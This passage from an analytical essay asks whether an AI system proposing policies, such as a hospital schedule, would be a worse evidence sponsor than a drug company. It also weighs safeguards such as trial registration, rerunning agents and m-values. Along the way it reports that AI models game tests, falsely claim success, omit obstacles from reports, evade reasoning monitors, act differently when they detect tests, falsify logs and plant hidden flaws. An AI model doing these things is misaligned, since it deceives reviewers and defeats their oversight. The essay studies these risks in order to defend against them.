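OpenAI's November safety report on its GPT-6.2 models gives some grounds for that worry. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An AI proposer that did this when writing up a hospital pilot would be reporting selectively, even if nobody had asked it for a favourable result.

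## Arguments about how much worse a capable AI proposer makes the problem

Since none of those systems was a full AI proposer, the claim that one would be a worse sponsor than a drug company rests partly on argument. The argument has five premises, some much stronger than others. An AI system can search for favourable evidence more easily. It can fit the proposal itself to the test. It shapes the evidence at every stage, so one mistake can affect them all. It proposes novel outcomes, and nobody has agreed how to measure their success. It also has less to lose than a company if someone catches it.

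### Cheaper search

A drug company can screen thousands of molecules but can afford human trials for only a few. An AI system, by contrast, could draft 10,000 hospital schedules overnight and simulate each one on the forty hospitals' past records. The agents that analysed immigration data fitted each model for less than two cents. A statistician who needed an hour per model, at $50 an hour, would have cost about 3,000 times as much. In the formal models, a sponsor whose evidence costs nothing has no reason to hold back a worthless product.

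Fast search also helps with some goals more than others. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes an example from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Someone can use trial and error to find ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob decide whether he should, because no quick test shows whether the advice was good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. An AI proposer could likewise find a schedule that shortens the measured wait much faster than it could find one that makes the region healthier.

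However, pilots remain slow and expensive even as simulations get cheaper. If all 10,000 schedules are useless, the one that did best in simulation still has only a one-in-forty chance of passing a pilot with new patients. So if the reviewer sees every pilot, simulating more schedules doesn't increase the risk of being misled by a lucky result.

Search that takes little compute does more harm when the simulation and the pilot share a fault, such as an endpoint that the greeter at the door can satisfy.

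### Proposals that fit the test

A drug company can choose healthy patients or a weak comparator for its trial, but it can't redesign the molecule to lower blood pressure only when a nurse is taking readings. An AI proposer can fit a hospital schedule to the pilot that tests it, because it can set all of the schedule's hundreds of details. If the pilot counts return visits for six weeks, the AI can book follow-up appointments for the seventh week, so that most problems surface after the count has ended.

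In a simple model, a system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, and each score is the candidate's true value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and both follow a normal curve with an average of zero and a variance of 1 (variance is a measure of spread). The winner scores about 4.6 on average, but its true value is only about 2.3, because value and error vary equally and each supplies half of the score. If the variance of the error is 9 instead, the winner scores about 10.2, but nine tenths of that is error and its true value is only about 1.0.

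| Candidates tried | Score of the winner (error variance 1) | True value | Score of the winner (error variance 9) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

In the table, the winner's true value keeps rising as the system tries more candidates, even though its score increasingly overstates that value. A reviewer who knows how much value and error vary can correct for this by halving each score in the first case and dividing it by ten in the second, without knowing how many candidates the system tried. With errors of this kind, a wider search is good for everyone if the reviewer knows how noisy the scores are.

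Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the error variance is 1 again, but one candidate schedule in 1,000 also has a flaw that adds 20 points to its score and nothing to its value. Among 100 candidates, there is about a 10% chance that at least one has the flaw, and the winner is worth 1.6 on average. Among 1,000, the chance is 63%, and the winner's average value falls to about 1.0 even though its average score is much higher.

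A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme results, though rare, are far more common than on a normal curve. When the error is heavy-tailed and the value is not, almost every extremely high score comes from a huge error. As the search covers more candidates, the average value of the top scorer eventually falls back to that of a candidate picked at random.

These calculations assume that the system finds errors by chance. A system that looks for them does not need 1,000 attempts, because it can put the greeter into every schedule it writes. If adding a point of error is easier than adding a point of value, a system that pursues only the score will work only on adding error. This may even reduce the value, since the nurse assigned as greeter is no longer treating patients.

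Current systems sometimes look for errors to exploit. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites figures from developers' reports on coding tasks that have no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since overtaken both, so these rates are probably out of date.

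### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described an extreme case of the problem in a thought experiment. People ask an AI system to design future worlds and agree to bring about any world that passes their inspection. The system is secretly malicious but must answer every question honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. Because a whole world is far more complicated than any set of inspection criteria, the system can look for a "siren world", which satisfies every criterion and hides as much misery as possible.

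Armstrong argues that the danger doesn't depend on malice, because siren worlds exist among the possibilities whether or not anyone designs them. An unlimited search for the world that best passes inspection could find one. More often it would find what he calls a marketing world, which is built only to look good and has no particular reason to be good. Adding a summary statistic, an automated check and a final interview doesn't solve the problem, because the search would then select worlds that pass all three.

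He grants that a siren world needs extra machinery to hide its misery, so truly good worlds may outnumber siren worlds. The argument's weak point is that nobody knows whether the best-looking options are usually worse than other acceptable ones. For example, actually shortening waits may be the simplest way to make them look short. In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson mention a related observation by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that people have relied on more measures and pursued them harder since the industrial revolution, yet things have kept getting better.

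As a remedy, Armstrong proposes searching less. People could accept the first world that is good enough, or choose at random among the acceptable ones. He acknowledges that the best of a thousand random worlds, though unlikely to be a siren, is also unlikely to be very good.

In Armstrong's thought experiment, inspectors judge a description and then get the entire world at once. Staged approval includes a pilot, which lets reviewers see what happens when a small part of the plan is tried on real patients. This protects only against harms that show up on a small scale and during the pilot.

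Some evidence also suggests that a proposal chosen for its score can be good. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had set AI agents to find training methods that reduce faults such as deception in a language model. The best method against deception improved the scores the agents were working on, reduced deception in a separate audit based on longer conversations, and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Anthropic was reporting on its own system, but this is the result one would expect if most of the winning score reflected real value.

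### One designer at every stage

Suppose each of three stages lets through 5% of bad proposals, and the stages fail independently. A bad proposal would pass all three with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%, or one in 8,000.

Now suppose that four of those five percentage points come from a blind spot that all three stages share. The 4% of bad proposals that fall into the blind spot pass all three stages, and the other 96% almost never do. About 4% of bad proposals therefore get through, 320 times as many as before. A fourth stage with the same blind spot would barely change that figure.

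The hospital schedule could easily have such a blind spot. Suppose it shortens waits by sending patients to neighbouring hospitals whenever the emergency department is full. When two hospitals try it, the other 38 can take the extra patients, and when ten try it, the other 30 may still cope. Once all forty adopt it, no hospitals are left to take the extra patients. Both pilots would measure the waits correctly, but their results would not hold when every hospital used the schedule.

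Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the same mistake in safety research. An AI system writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is safe. A reader who treats the papers as ten independent findings will conclude that the risk is tiny. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they all fail. Papers written by systems that share training data and model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may rest on shared assumptions that no reader notices. The problem can exist even if no two papers look related when compared.

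But drug companies also design all their own trials, and they can repeat a low comparison dose or a poor endpoint from one phase to the next. So the premise holds only if an AI proposer's errors are more alike than a company's. This is plausible because the people who design a company's trials, treat its patients and analyse its data have different training and sometimes disagree, while an AI proposer may do most of this work with copies of one model. But nobody has measured the difference, and the four points out of five are only an illustration. If the common blind spot were half a point, about 0.5% of bad proposals would pass all three stages, still about 40 times as many as with independent stages.

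The reviewer can also break the pattern by having somebody else design the third stage. If that stage passes 5% of bad proposals, whether or not they are in the first designer's blind spot, the share that passes every stage falls from 4% to about 0.2%.

Using a second AI system to supervise the first may achieve less than this. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers systems in which a supervising agent assigns tasks to other agents and combines their answers. The other agents have information that the supervisor lacks, so they can mislead it much as a sponsor can mislead a reviewer. If the supervisor runs on the same model as they do, it may also share their blind spots.

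### No agreed endpoint and no record of failures

Doctors have measured blood pressure for more than a century and know roughly how it relates to strokes. Nobody has comparable experience with an arrangement that has never existed, so reviewers may not know what to measure, how long to wait or what a typical failure looks like.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success and experts may reasonably disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, people make systematic errors. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after decades of experiment and a new theory. An AI system trained on human approval will learn to avoid the errors that people notice, so the errors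 that remain will mostly be ones they miss.

AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers have never seen from a human sponsor. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that saves a test for deceptive behaviour in a file named "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can tell from the filename that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

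How much this premise matters depends on the proposal. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they can check whether a number improved. In ordinary science, they need judgement, but experiments keep correcting it. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to rely on thinking alone, and these fields have a much poorer record of agreement and progress.

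The hospital schedule belongs with ordinary science because counting deaths and return visits is uncontroversial. A plan to replace a city's elected council with some new kind of assembly is closer to the conceptual end. The people who would judge it disagree about what a council is for, so the premise is hard to rebut for that kind of proposal.

Trying a plan on a small scale turns some conceptual questions into empirical ones, but the answers may come late. Hydrogenated vegetable oil, for example, would have passed a six-week pilot. A commenter on a post by the AI researcher John Wentworth lists it with zeppelins and supersonic airliners among the ideas whose faults became clear only after people had built and used them, in some cases decades later.

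### Less to lose

A company that games a trial risks lawsuits, unfavourable trials funded by rivals, and exposure through its employees and their emails, but an AI proposer has no money to pay damages and no colleague who might resign over the deception.

The people around an AI proposer do have something to lose. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economics of principal-agent problems and the common law on people who act for others to AI agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) uses the same perspective to analyse who may be liable when people delegate tasks to such systems. If a court could hold a developer or a health authority responsible for a harmful schedule, that organization would have a reason to check the evidence before submitting it.

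A health authority's liability for its AI system is less direct than a company's liability for its own conduct. When a company hides a failed trial, at least some of the people who would suffer from a lawsuit know about it. A health authority may not know that its AI system tried 200 endpoints. The threat of a lawsuit can make the authority more careful, but the authority still won't know about something that nobody has looked for.

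The comparison also overstates how well the restraints on companies work. The documents in the court cases took years to come out, and the companies had gone ahead despite the risk. Losing a restraint that worked so slowly may not make much difference. This premise seems the weakest of the five, at least while a known organization operates the system and has to answer for it.

### Whether smarter agents are worse agents

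Hanson disputes the overall conclusion. In principal-agent models, an agent may earn an "agency rent", which is more than it would take to hire it, because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. Hanson says researchers have found that problems tend to get worse when agents can hide more, when outcomes are noisier, and when agents are harder to replace or can coordinate more easily. They have not found that problems get worse when agents are more intelligent. Most models assume that agents reason perfectly, and these models typically predict modest losses.

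He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers to run the kingdom. He argues that the child would not obviously be worse off with cleverer advisers, and suspects the child would be better off.

The model by Bates and colleagues fits his point, since a demanding test deters only a company that calculates its chances correctly. But the reviewer in that model also knows exactly how likely a placebo is to pass. If an AI proposer finds a new way to pass, that knowledge is out of date.

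Carlier and Davidson examined the literature and spoke to several economists who work on contracts, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out harmful actions the principal did not foresee. Most also assume that a court will enforce whatever the parties agree. A small change in the assumptions can completely change the best contract.

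They concluded that the research neither refutes the worry about AI nor does much to support it. A few economists have modelled principals who overlook some of the agent's options, but in those models the bad outcome follows almost directly from that assumption. How often a real reviewer would overlook something is still an open question, and it can't be settled with a model.

Hanson replied in the comments that critics can make the same complaint about assumptions in any field. He wrote that real employers and clients are often unaware of what their agents could do, and that anyone who thinks AI is a special case should build a model that shows it.

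In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, his reply to Hanson, Armstrong answered the example of the young monarch by pointing to rulers who lost their thrones as children. A commenter objected that a list of deposed children will inevitably make child rulers look vulnerable, and that advisers have overthrown plenty of adult emperors too. A fair test would compare how often child and adult rulers were overthrown, but neither side gave those figures.

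Hanson is right that intelligence alone isn't the problem, but several of the conditions he lists could apply to an AI proposer. It can hide thousands of analyses, and an authority that relies on one system may find it hard to replace that system. Copies of a system can also coordinate, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Carlier and Davidson note, however, that competition among AI agents might keep their rents low, because copying an AI system is much easier than training another worker. But competition between copies would do little about a blind spot they all share.

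### Whether checking is easier than proposing

If reviewers could easily recognise a bad proposal, it would hardly matter how the proposer found it. Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. The dispute over this claim has mostly concerned alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, but the same question arises for any proposal.

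In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gives examples of things that are easier to judge than to do. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match although they could never play at that level. Shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers separately, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them.

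Chance could account for much of the 77% agreement. If two committees each accept a quarter of the papers at random, they will agree about 62% of the time, mostly because both reject the same papers. With 77% agreement, each would still reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted. Leike adds that agreement was much higher for the best papers, at 94%. Reviewers of hospital schedules might similarly agree on an outstanding schedule but disagree about the rest.

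Leike also names cases where checking is hard. Dietary supplements often don't contain what the label claims, because buyers would need a laboratory to find out. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. He leaves open how much easier checking is when reviewers can't safely run what they are checking.

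In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, Wentworth argues that hidden faults are normal even in everyday goods. If he studied his chair, keyboard or refrigerator closely, he would usually find a defect that made his life worse and that he hadn't noticed when he bought it. Manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers don't see. With AI, delegation would be unsafe if even one property were both essential to safety and hard to check.

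Another commenter replied that this answers a different claim, since checking only has to be easier than producing, and a buyer can spot a bad refrigerator with far less effort than it takes to build a good one. That is true and explains why delegation is useful, but it doesn't settle whether staged approval is safe, because a strategic sponsor can also produce something that passes without being good. For approval, the important comparison is between the effort of checking and the effort of deceiving. The schedule with a greeter takes less work than a good schedule, and possibly less than a thorough review.

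Carlsmith suggests that reviewers can improve their side of that comparison by evaluating the output, such as a report on a pilot, or the process that produced it. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but only if the detective also thinks Bob couldn't have invented such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would prove nothing. Likewise, a manager's checks may catch a programmer's honest mistakes but not bugs the programmer has deliberately hidden, so the manager needs some reason to trust the programmer.

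As proposals become harder to check directly, reviewers have to rely more on what they know about the proposer. AI assistants can help by splitting a proposal into smaller questions or arguing for and against it, but Carlsmith doubts that this will always be enough. He doesn't expect ordinary online workers to be able to assess new work in string theory, however well AI systems debate it. He is more hopeful about research that experiments can test, and thinks AI could do a lot of it safely if developers can rule out sabotage by the AI.

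### How an AI could be the easier sponsor

A reviewer can rerun an AI proposer on varied versions of the pilot data, as researchers did with coding agents, and see whether its choice of analysis depends on the results. Investigators can't run this test on a company, so they can't find out, for example, which count of deaths Merck would have reported in 2001 if the other one had looked better.

Developers can also retrain a system that selects its evidence, whereas a company's habits may outlast several chief executives. But developers may train the system on the approval of reviewers who miss things, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that this removes the mistakes those reviewers would have caught anyway.

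A reviewer might look inside the system. Carlsmith argues that if researchers could tell what an AI system was trying to do, they would have good evidence about its work even where they couldn't check it directly. Weaker methods that only ruled out certain kinds of deception would still help. Observing behaviour is easier, but less reliable if the system can tell it is being tested.

Finally, an AI system need not gain anything from approval, whereas a drug company that has spent $300 million on trials badly wants it. Developers could reward an AI proposer for accurately predicting a pilot's results, even when the pilot fails. Carlier and Davidson note that AI systems work without wages, although computing power could play a similar role for a system that wanted more of it. An AI proposer loses its advantage over the drug company if the developer trains it to win approval.

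### An estimate for each factor

| Factor | An AI proposer compared with a drug company | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of search | Thousands of times cheaper for an analysis or simulation, but little cheaper for a real pilot | High for the cost. The harm is small if the reviewer sees every pilot and the endpoint is sound |
| Proposals fitted to the test | About the same with a sound endpoint, far worse with one that the system can satisfy cheaply | Moderate for the direction, low for the size |
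| Shared blind spots | Possibly tens or hundreds of times as many bad approvals as with independent stages, though part of that excess applies to companies too | High for the arithmetic, low for the size of real blind spots |
| Missing endpoints and track record | Slightly worse for a hospital schedule, much worse for a new political institution | Moderate |
| Weaker outside restraints | Somewhat worse, or no worse if a known organization is liable | Low |
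| Reruns, retraining and inspection | Better, and perhaps much better for detecting selective reporting | High for reruns, low for inspecting motives |

These estimates should not be multiplied together because the factors overlap. A bad endpoint makes it dangerous that the system can search many proposals with little effort, gives the system something to fit its proposal to and, if the later stages use it too, creates the shared blind spot. So an AI system could be a better or a worse sponsor than a drug company, depending on who chooses the endpoint. It will probably be worse if it measures waits to the first contact with a nurse in all three stages. But it may well be easier to check than a company selling monitoring devices if the health authority chooses time to treatment as the endpoint, counts patients sent to other hospitals and can rerun the analysis.

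## Safeguards against a sponsor who shapes the evidence

A safeguard against one kind of gaming may not prevent another. A public register exposes a hidden trial, but the sponsor can still choose an endpoint that a superficial change, such as posting a greeter at the door, would satisfy. Drug regulators have decades of experience with registration, data access and independent trials. The methods designed for AI date from 2026, and researchers have tested them only on agents that had nothing to gain from approval.

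### Registering trials in advance

Evidence that registering trials in advance makes a difference comes from American heart research. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary endpoint. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones. About half of the later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which the researchers might have presented as the main result if they had not already named a different one.

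Registration probably contributed to the fall from 57% to 8%, but the fall is too large to credit to registration alone. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the period, so a new treatment had less room to do better. The earlier trials may also have tested the most promising ideas, and journals were becoming stricter in general. These trials were publicly funded, so they are weak evidence about companies. Oostrom's comparison of psychiatric drugs is more relevant because it measures the advantage of being the sponsor. That advantage fell by about two thirds after journals began to require registration, and registration probably helped there too.

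Many sponsors ignore the rules on reporting. A 2007 American law requires them to post results from many trials on the public registry, usually within a year of the last main measurement. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Companies did better than universities. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but at the time of the study the government had not fined anyone.

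A health authority could enforce registration of hospital pilots more easily, because it can refuse to let an unregistered pilot start. It could also require a more exact plan, because an AI proposer can write its whole analysis as a program before the pilot begins. The registry can store that program, which fixes the meaning of "improvement" in advance. Registration would still not reveal what the proposer did beforehand, such as simulating 200 versions of the pilot and choosing the one with the best results.

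### Patient data and real-time reporting

The FDA receives individual patients' records, so it can check for specification search and for the kind of relabelling that hid suicidal behaviour in Study 329. The European Medicines Agency has mostly relied on companies' own analyses, but in 2022 it began a pilot to find out what it would gain from the raw data.

The records help only if they include the right patients. In the rofecoxib case, a reviewer with complete data on everyone taking the pills would still have missed the deaths of people who had stopped.

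Access to the pilot data becomes more valuable to a reviewer when the proposer is an AI, because the reviewer can use AI too and fit a thousand models to the data for less than $20. But the data should go straight from the hospitals' computers to the reviewer. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own logs, so a reviewer shouldn't rely on records that pass through the system under review.

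FDA's 2026 pilot of real-time trial reporting gives the agency earlier access to data. If results arrive while patients are still being treated, a sponsor can't quietly drop a failing trial or revise the early records once it knows how the trial ended. The pilot is too new to show whether companies behave differently under it. Real-time reporting doesn't fix a weak comparator, and it adds the risk that a reviewer who watches every result may approve a useless product during a lucky streak. The running scores used in e-value contracts avoid that risk because they remain valid however often someone checks them.

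### Trials that the sponsor does not run

Drug companies' comparisons of antipsychotics usually favoured the sponsor's drug. The US National Institute of Mental Health paid for an independent comparison, CATIE, which published its main results in 2005. It enrolled 1,493 people with schizophrenia at 57 sites and measured how long they stayed on their assigned drug.

Within 18 months, 64% of the patients on olanzapine had stopped taking it, compared with 74% on risperidone, 79% on ziprasidone, 82% on quetiapine and 75% on perphenazine, a cheap drug from the 1950s. So perphenazine did about as well as three of the four newer drugs. None of the newer drugs' manufacturers had much reason to pay for this comparison. More patients stayed on olanzapine, but it also caused the most weight gain.

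The publicly funded CATIE trial was also criticised for its design. It allowed up to 30 mg of olanzapine a day, although the approved maximum was 20 mg, and critics said this gave olanzapine an advantage. The manufacturers had supplied the drugs and advised on how to use their own products. An independent trial removes the motive to favour one drug, but its designers can still choose the wrong doses.

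CATIE cost more than $40 million, so governments can afford few trials like it, and its results came years after the newer drugs had taken over the market. A six-week hospital pilot is much cheaper, so a health authority could run all of its pilots itself. The AI proposer would then no longer choose the comparator, site or endpoint.

### Rerunning the agent

Rerunning an AI agent on different data can show whether its choice of analysis depends on the results. Gunsilius and colleagues also use the reruns to correct the agent's p-values.

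One of their examples is Luna's finding on immigration and support for welfare, which had a p-value of 0.0123. The team ran Luna's finished program on random subsets of 16 of the 46 countries and counted a subset as favourable if the p-value was 0.0123 or lower. In the reruns described earlier, fresh copies of Luna chose the same analysis 15.8% of the time on the favourable subsets and 6.4% of the time on the rest.

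If immigration had no real link with support, only about 1.2% of datasets would be favourable, so Luna's overall rate of choosing this analysis would be about 6.5%, close to the lower figure. Luna was therefore 2.42 times as likely to choose the analysis when it looked good as it was in general. The correction multiplies the p-value by that ratio:

corrected p-value = 0.0123 × 2.42 ≈ 0.030

The original p-value is the chance that this analysis would look this good by luck. The ratio measures how much more common such lucky results are among those Luna reports. A ratio of 1 would leave the p-value unchanged. Here the finding remains significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than Luna reported.

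The table shows how often results were significant before and after the correction. The last column gives the rate for someone who chose the right test before seeing the data.

| Data given to Luna | Luna's own p-value | Corrected result | Test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| Three real studies, treatment shuffled or invented | 97% | 6% | 5% |
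| Simulated trials, employment raised by 6.2 points | 100% | 49% | 79% |
| Simulated trials, employment raised by 9.6 points | 100% | 88% | 99% |

The correction removed almost all the false findings, but it also removed many true ones when the effect was moderate. In the simulated trials with no effect, the typical ratio was 19, so a p-value had to be below about 0.0026 to remain significant. A reviewer who knows what to measure should therefore fix the test in advance. The correction is useful when the agent has been free to explore and no new data are coming. If a second pilot is planned anyway, running the first pilot's program unchanged on the new patients is simpler.

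The method also takes many reruns. The first row of the table needed 640 for each dataset, and in 19 of the 99 datasets none of the copies chose the original analysis again. When that happens, the method can't produce an estimate and the finding is treated as not significant. For Luna's minimum-wage result, about 3,000 reruns raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043, with a margin of error that reached 0.052, just too high for the finding to count as significant under the team's test.

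### What the replay correction assumes

The subsets must contain independent units. In the immigration data these were whole countries, because people in one country share its politics and economy. In the first stage of the hospital example, two hospitals adopt the new schedule. Patients in the same hospital share staff and a building, so the independent units are the hospitals, and two are too few to draw useful subsets from. The method might work, with difficulty, at the ten-hospital stage, but it would be better suited to a trial that assigned individual patients at random.

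The most important assumption is that the agent's selection is stable. Gunsilius and colleagues replay the agent on small datasets and apply the ratio to the full one, so the agent must favor good results at least as strongly on the small datasets as it did on the full one. If it doesn't, the correction is too weak, and they point out that more reruns can't fix this.

A strategic agent could easily break this condition, though an ordinary one may well meet it. Suppose the full pilot has 2,000 patients and each rerun has 200. The agent could search hard whenever it saw 2,000 patients, and pick its analysis without looking at the results whenever it saw 200. Its ratio would then be 1, so its best-looking result would pass without correction.

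The team saw signs of this problem in early experiments, when agents noticed that the sample size given in the description of the data didn't match the data and spent time trying to reconcile the two. The team then rewrote the descriptions to match and made sure that nothing in an agent's files revealed the rerun. That was enough for agents with no reason to hide, but it might not be for a system trained to win approval, especially as newer models show more signs of recognising tests.

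A reviewer could make the trick harder by rerunning the agent on datasets of the original size. One way is to shuffle the record of which patients received the treatment, so that any effect the agent finds is false. If the agent still reported a significant benefit in most of the shuffled datasets, the reviewer would know that its method often produces false positives, though the test wouldn't give a corrected p-value for the original finding.

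The method also assumes that agents report honestly, which the team calls "trust your agent". Each copy describes its analysis and then judges whether it matches the original, so a strategic agent could lower its ratio by claiming matches on unfavourable data. For the minimum-wage data, the team had a stronger model check the matches. A reviewer of an AI proposer should always use a separate checker, preferably one from another developer.

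The person using the agent can play the same trick, because the correction assumes that they fixed the prompt before seeing any results. If a health authority ran an agent with ten different prompts and submitted the best report, replaying only the winning prompt would not account for the selection among the ten. The reviewer would have to replay the whole procedure, including the choice of the best report.

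Finally, an agent can get a ratio of 1 honestly and still mislead by choosing a bad endpoint. For example, a proposer that always measures time to first contact with a nurse, whatever the data look like, isn't selecting by significance, so its p-value needs no correction.

### Comparing a result with other possible analyses

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the results that other reasonable analyses of the same data would have produced.

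Suppose an AI proposer reports that its schedule cut waits by 15 minutes. The reviewer has other agents analyse the same pilot in 1,000 defensible ways, and only 20 of those analyses show a cut of 15 minutes or more. The m-value is twice that share, or 0.04, to allow for extreme results in either direction, as with a two-sided p-value. A low m-value suggests that somebody picked an extreme result.

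The team tested this on the immigration and welfare survey that 42 teams of human researchers had analysed. Agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts produced more than 6,000 analyses for about $100, and 4,392 of them passed checks for quality and serious errors. The range of results was 2.8 times as wide as the average margin of error in a single analysis, so the choice of method created more uncertainty than the sampling of people did.

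If the human teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have had m-values below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among their statistically significant results it was 40%. Significant results tend to be extreme, so it is fairer to compare the 40% with the agents' significant results, of which 16.7% had m-values below 0.05. The human share was still more than twice as large. That fits selective reporting, although the human teams may also have made sensible choices that the agents rarely tried.

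The m-value depends on which analyses go into the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues object that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration prompts would make extreme anti-immigration results look ordinary, even though neither the data nor the reported analysis changed. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts and models matter. When they rebuilt the comparison with a different agent and model, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 line. That is reassuring about the choice of model, but the objection about prompts remains. An AI proposer that supplied the comparison set could fill it with analyses resembling its own, so the reviewer has to build the set.

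An m-value can also miss selection that the replay correction detects. Luna's immigration result had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, since about 12% of 811 analyses by similar agents were at least as negative. But the reruns showed that Luna was choosing analyses by significance. Luna's choice didn't stand out because the similar agents all tended to choose much the same analyses.

A result with a low m-value can still be correct. If 950 of 1,000 analyses ignore patients sent to other hospitals and 50 count them, the 50 are better, but their results will look extreme. When an m-value is low, a reviewer should ask why the proposer chose that analysis.

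### Committing before the next model exists

Sometimes an AI model measures the outcomes. To judge the safety of the hospital schedule, a pilot might use a language model to read patients' notes and identify return visits that happened because a nurse had sent someone home too early. A sponsor could reword the model's instructions until it attributed very few return visits to the schedule. Ordinary registration offers little protection, because the notes and the model may both be available before the sponsor registers anything, so it could try different instructions first.

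Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers develop their instructions and settings on current models, then register them with a list of the kinds of future model that would qualify. The researchers run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Nobody outside that model's developer can have tuned the instructions to it, because it wasn't available at registration.

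The team tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 had been written by AI. The answer should be none, since the public had no suitable tools then. For the second, a model read food diaries for pairs of consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. With no diet or other treatment between the two days, the second day should come out lower about half the time.

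Researchers tried 11 combinations of instructions and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diaries. On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed in the review task and 32 of 44 (73%) failed in the diary task.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven combinations had produced a false result on the previous model, and six of them failed to do so on Grok.

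These percentages are hard to interpret because the 53% mark is easy to reach by luck. A model that guessed at random on 100 diaries would reach it about 31% of the time. In the diary task, 24% of all 184 usable combinations of model and settings reached the mark, compared with 27% after a success on the previous model. So a hack that worked on one model gave almost no advantage on the next. The method depends on this, but many of the hacks may have worked only by chance. In the review task, 12% of all combinations reached the mark, compared with 26% after a success, so some of those hacks did carry over.

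More than a quarter of the hacks still worked on the next model. The failure rate was still at least 60% when the researcher deliberately registered the most promising combination, and at least 50% when only one company's models qualified. A reviewer would also want a stricter threshold. In the diary task, a result would need to reach 59% to be statistically significant at the usual level.

Waiting for a newer model without registering would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations, and a sponsor would need only one. The wait is short, with a median of about ten days between releases. When the team added real differences to the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did.

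A sponsor could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that another registry, OSF, makes plans public after a delay. But an AI proposer could write thousands of plans that don't look alike, so reviewers should accept only plans filed with them in advance, and should count those plans.

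If the company that built the AI proposer is also developing the next model, it could try the instructions on the unreleased model, register them and then release the model. The list of qualifying models should therefore exclude those from the proposer's developer.

### Sharing the cost of staged trials

The replay correction, the m-value and registration for a future model all make it harder to win approval with a bad product. Like any strict standard, they can also discourage sponsors with good products. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, look for an approval procedure that keeps the limit on false approvals while encouraging more companies to test uncertain products.

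In their model, neither the company nor the regulator knows how well the product works. The company runs one trial at a time, choosing the number of patients, and after each result it can continue or give up. The regulator turns each trial into an e-value and multiplies the e-values to get a running score. It approves the product once the score reaches 20, so a product below the required standard has at most a 5% chance of approval. If the regulator approves the product, it refunds a fixed share of all the trial costs.

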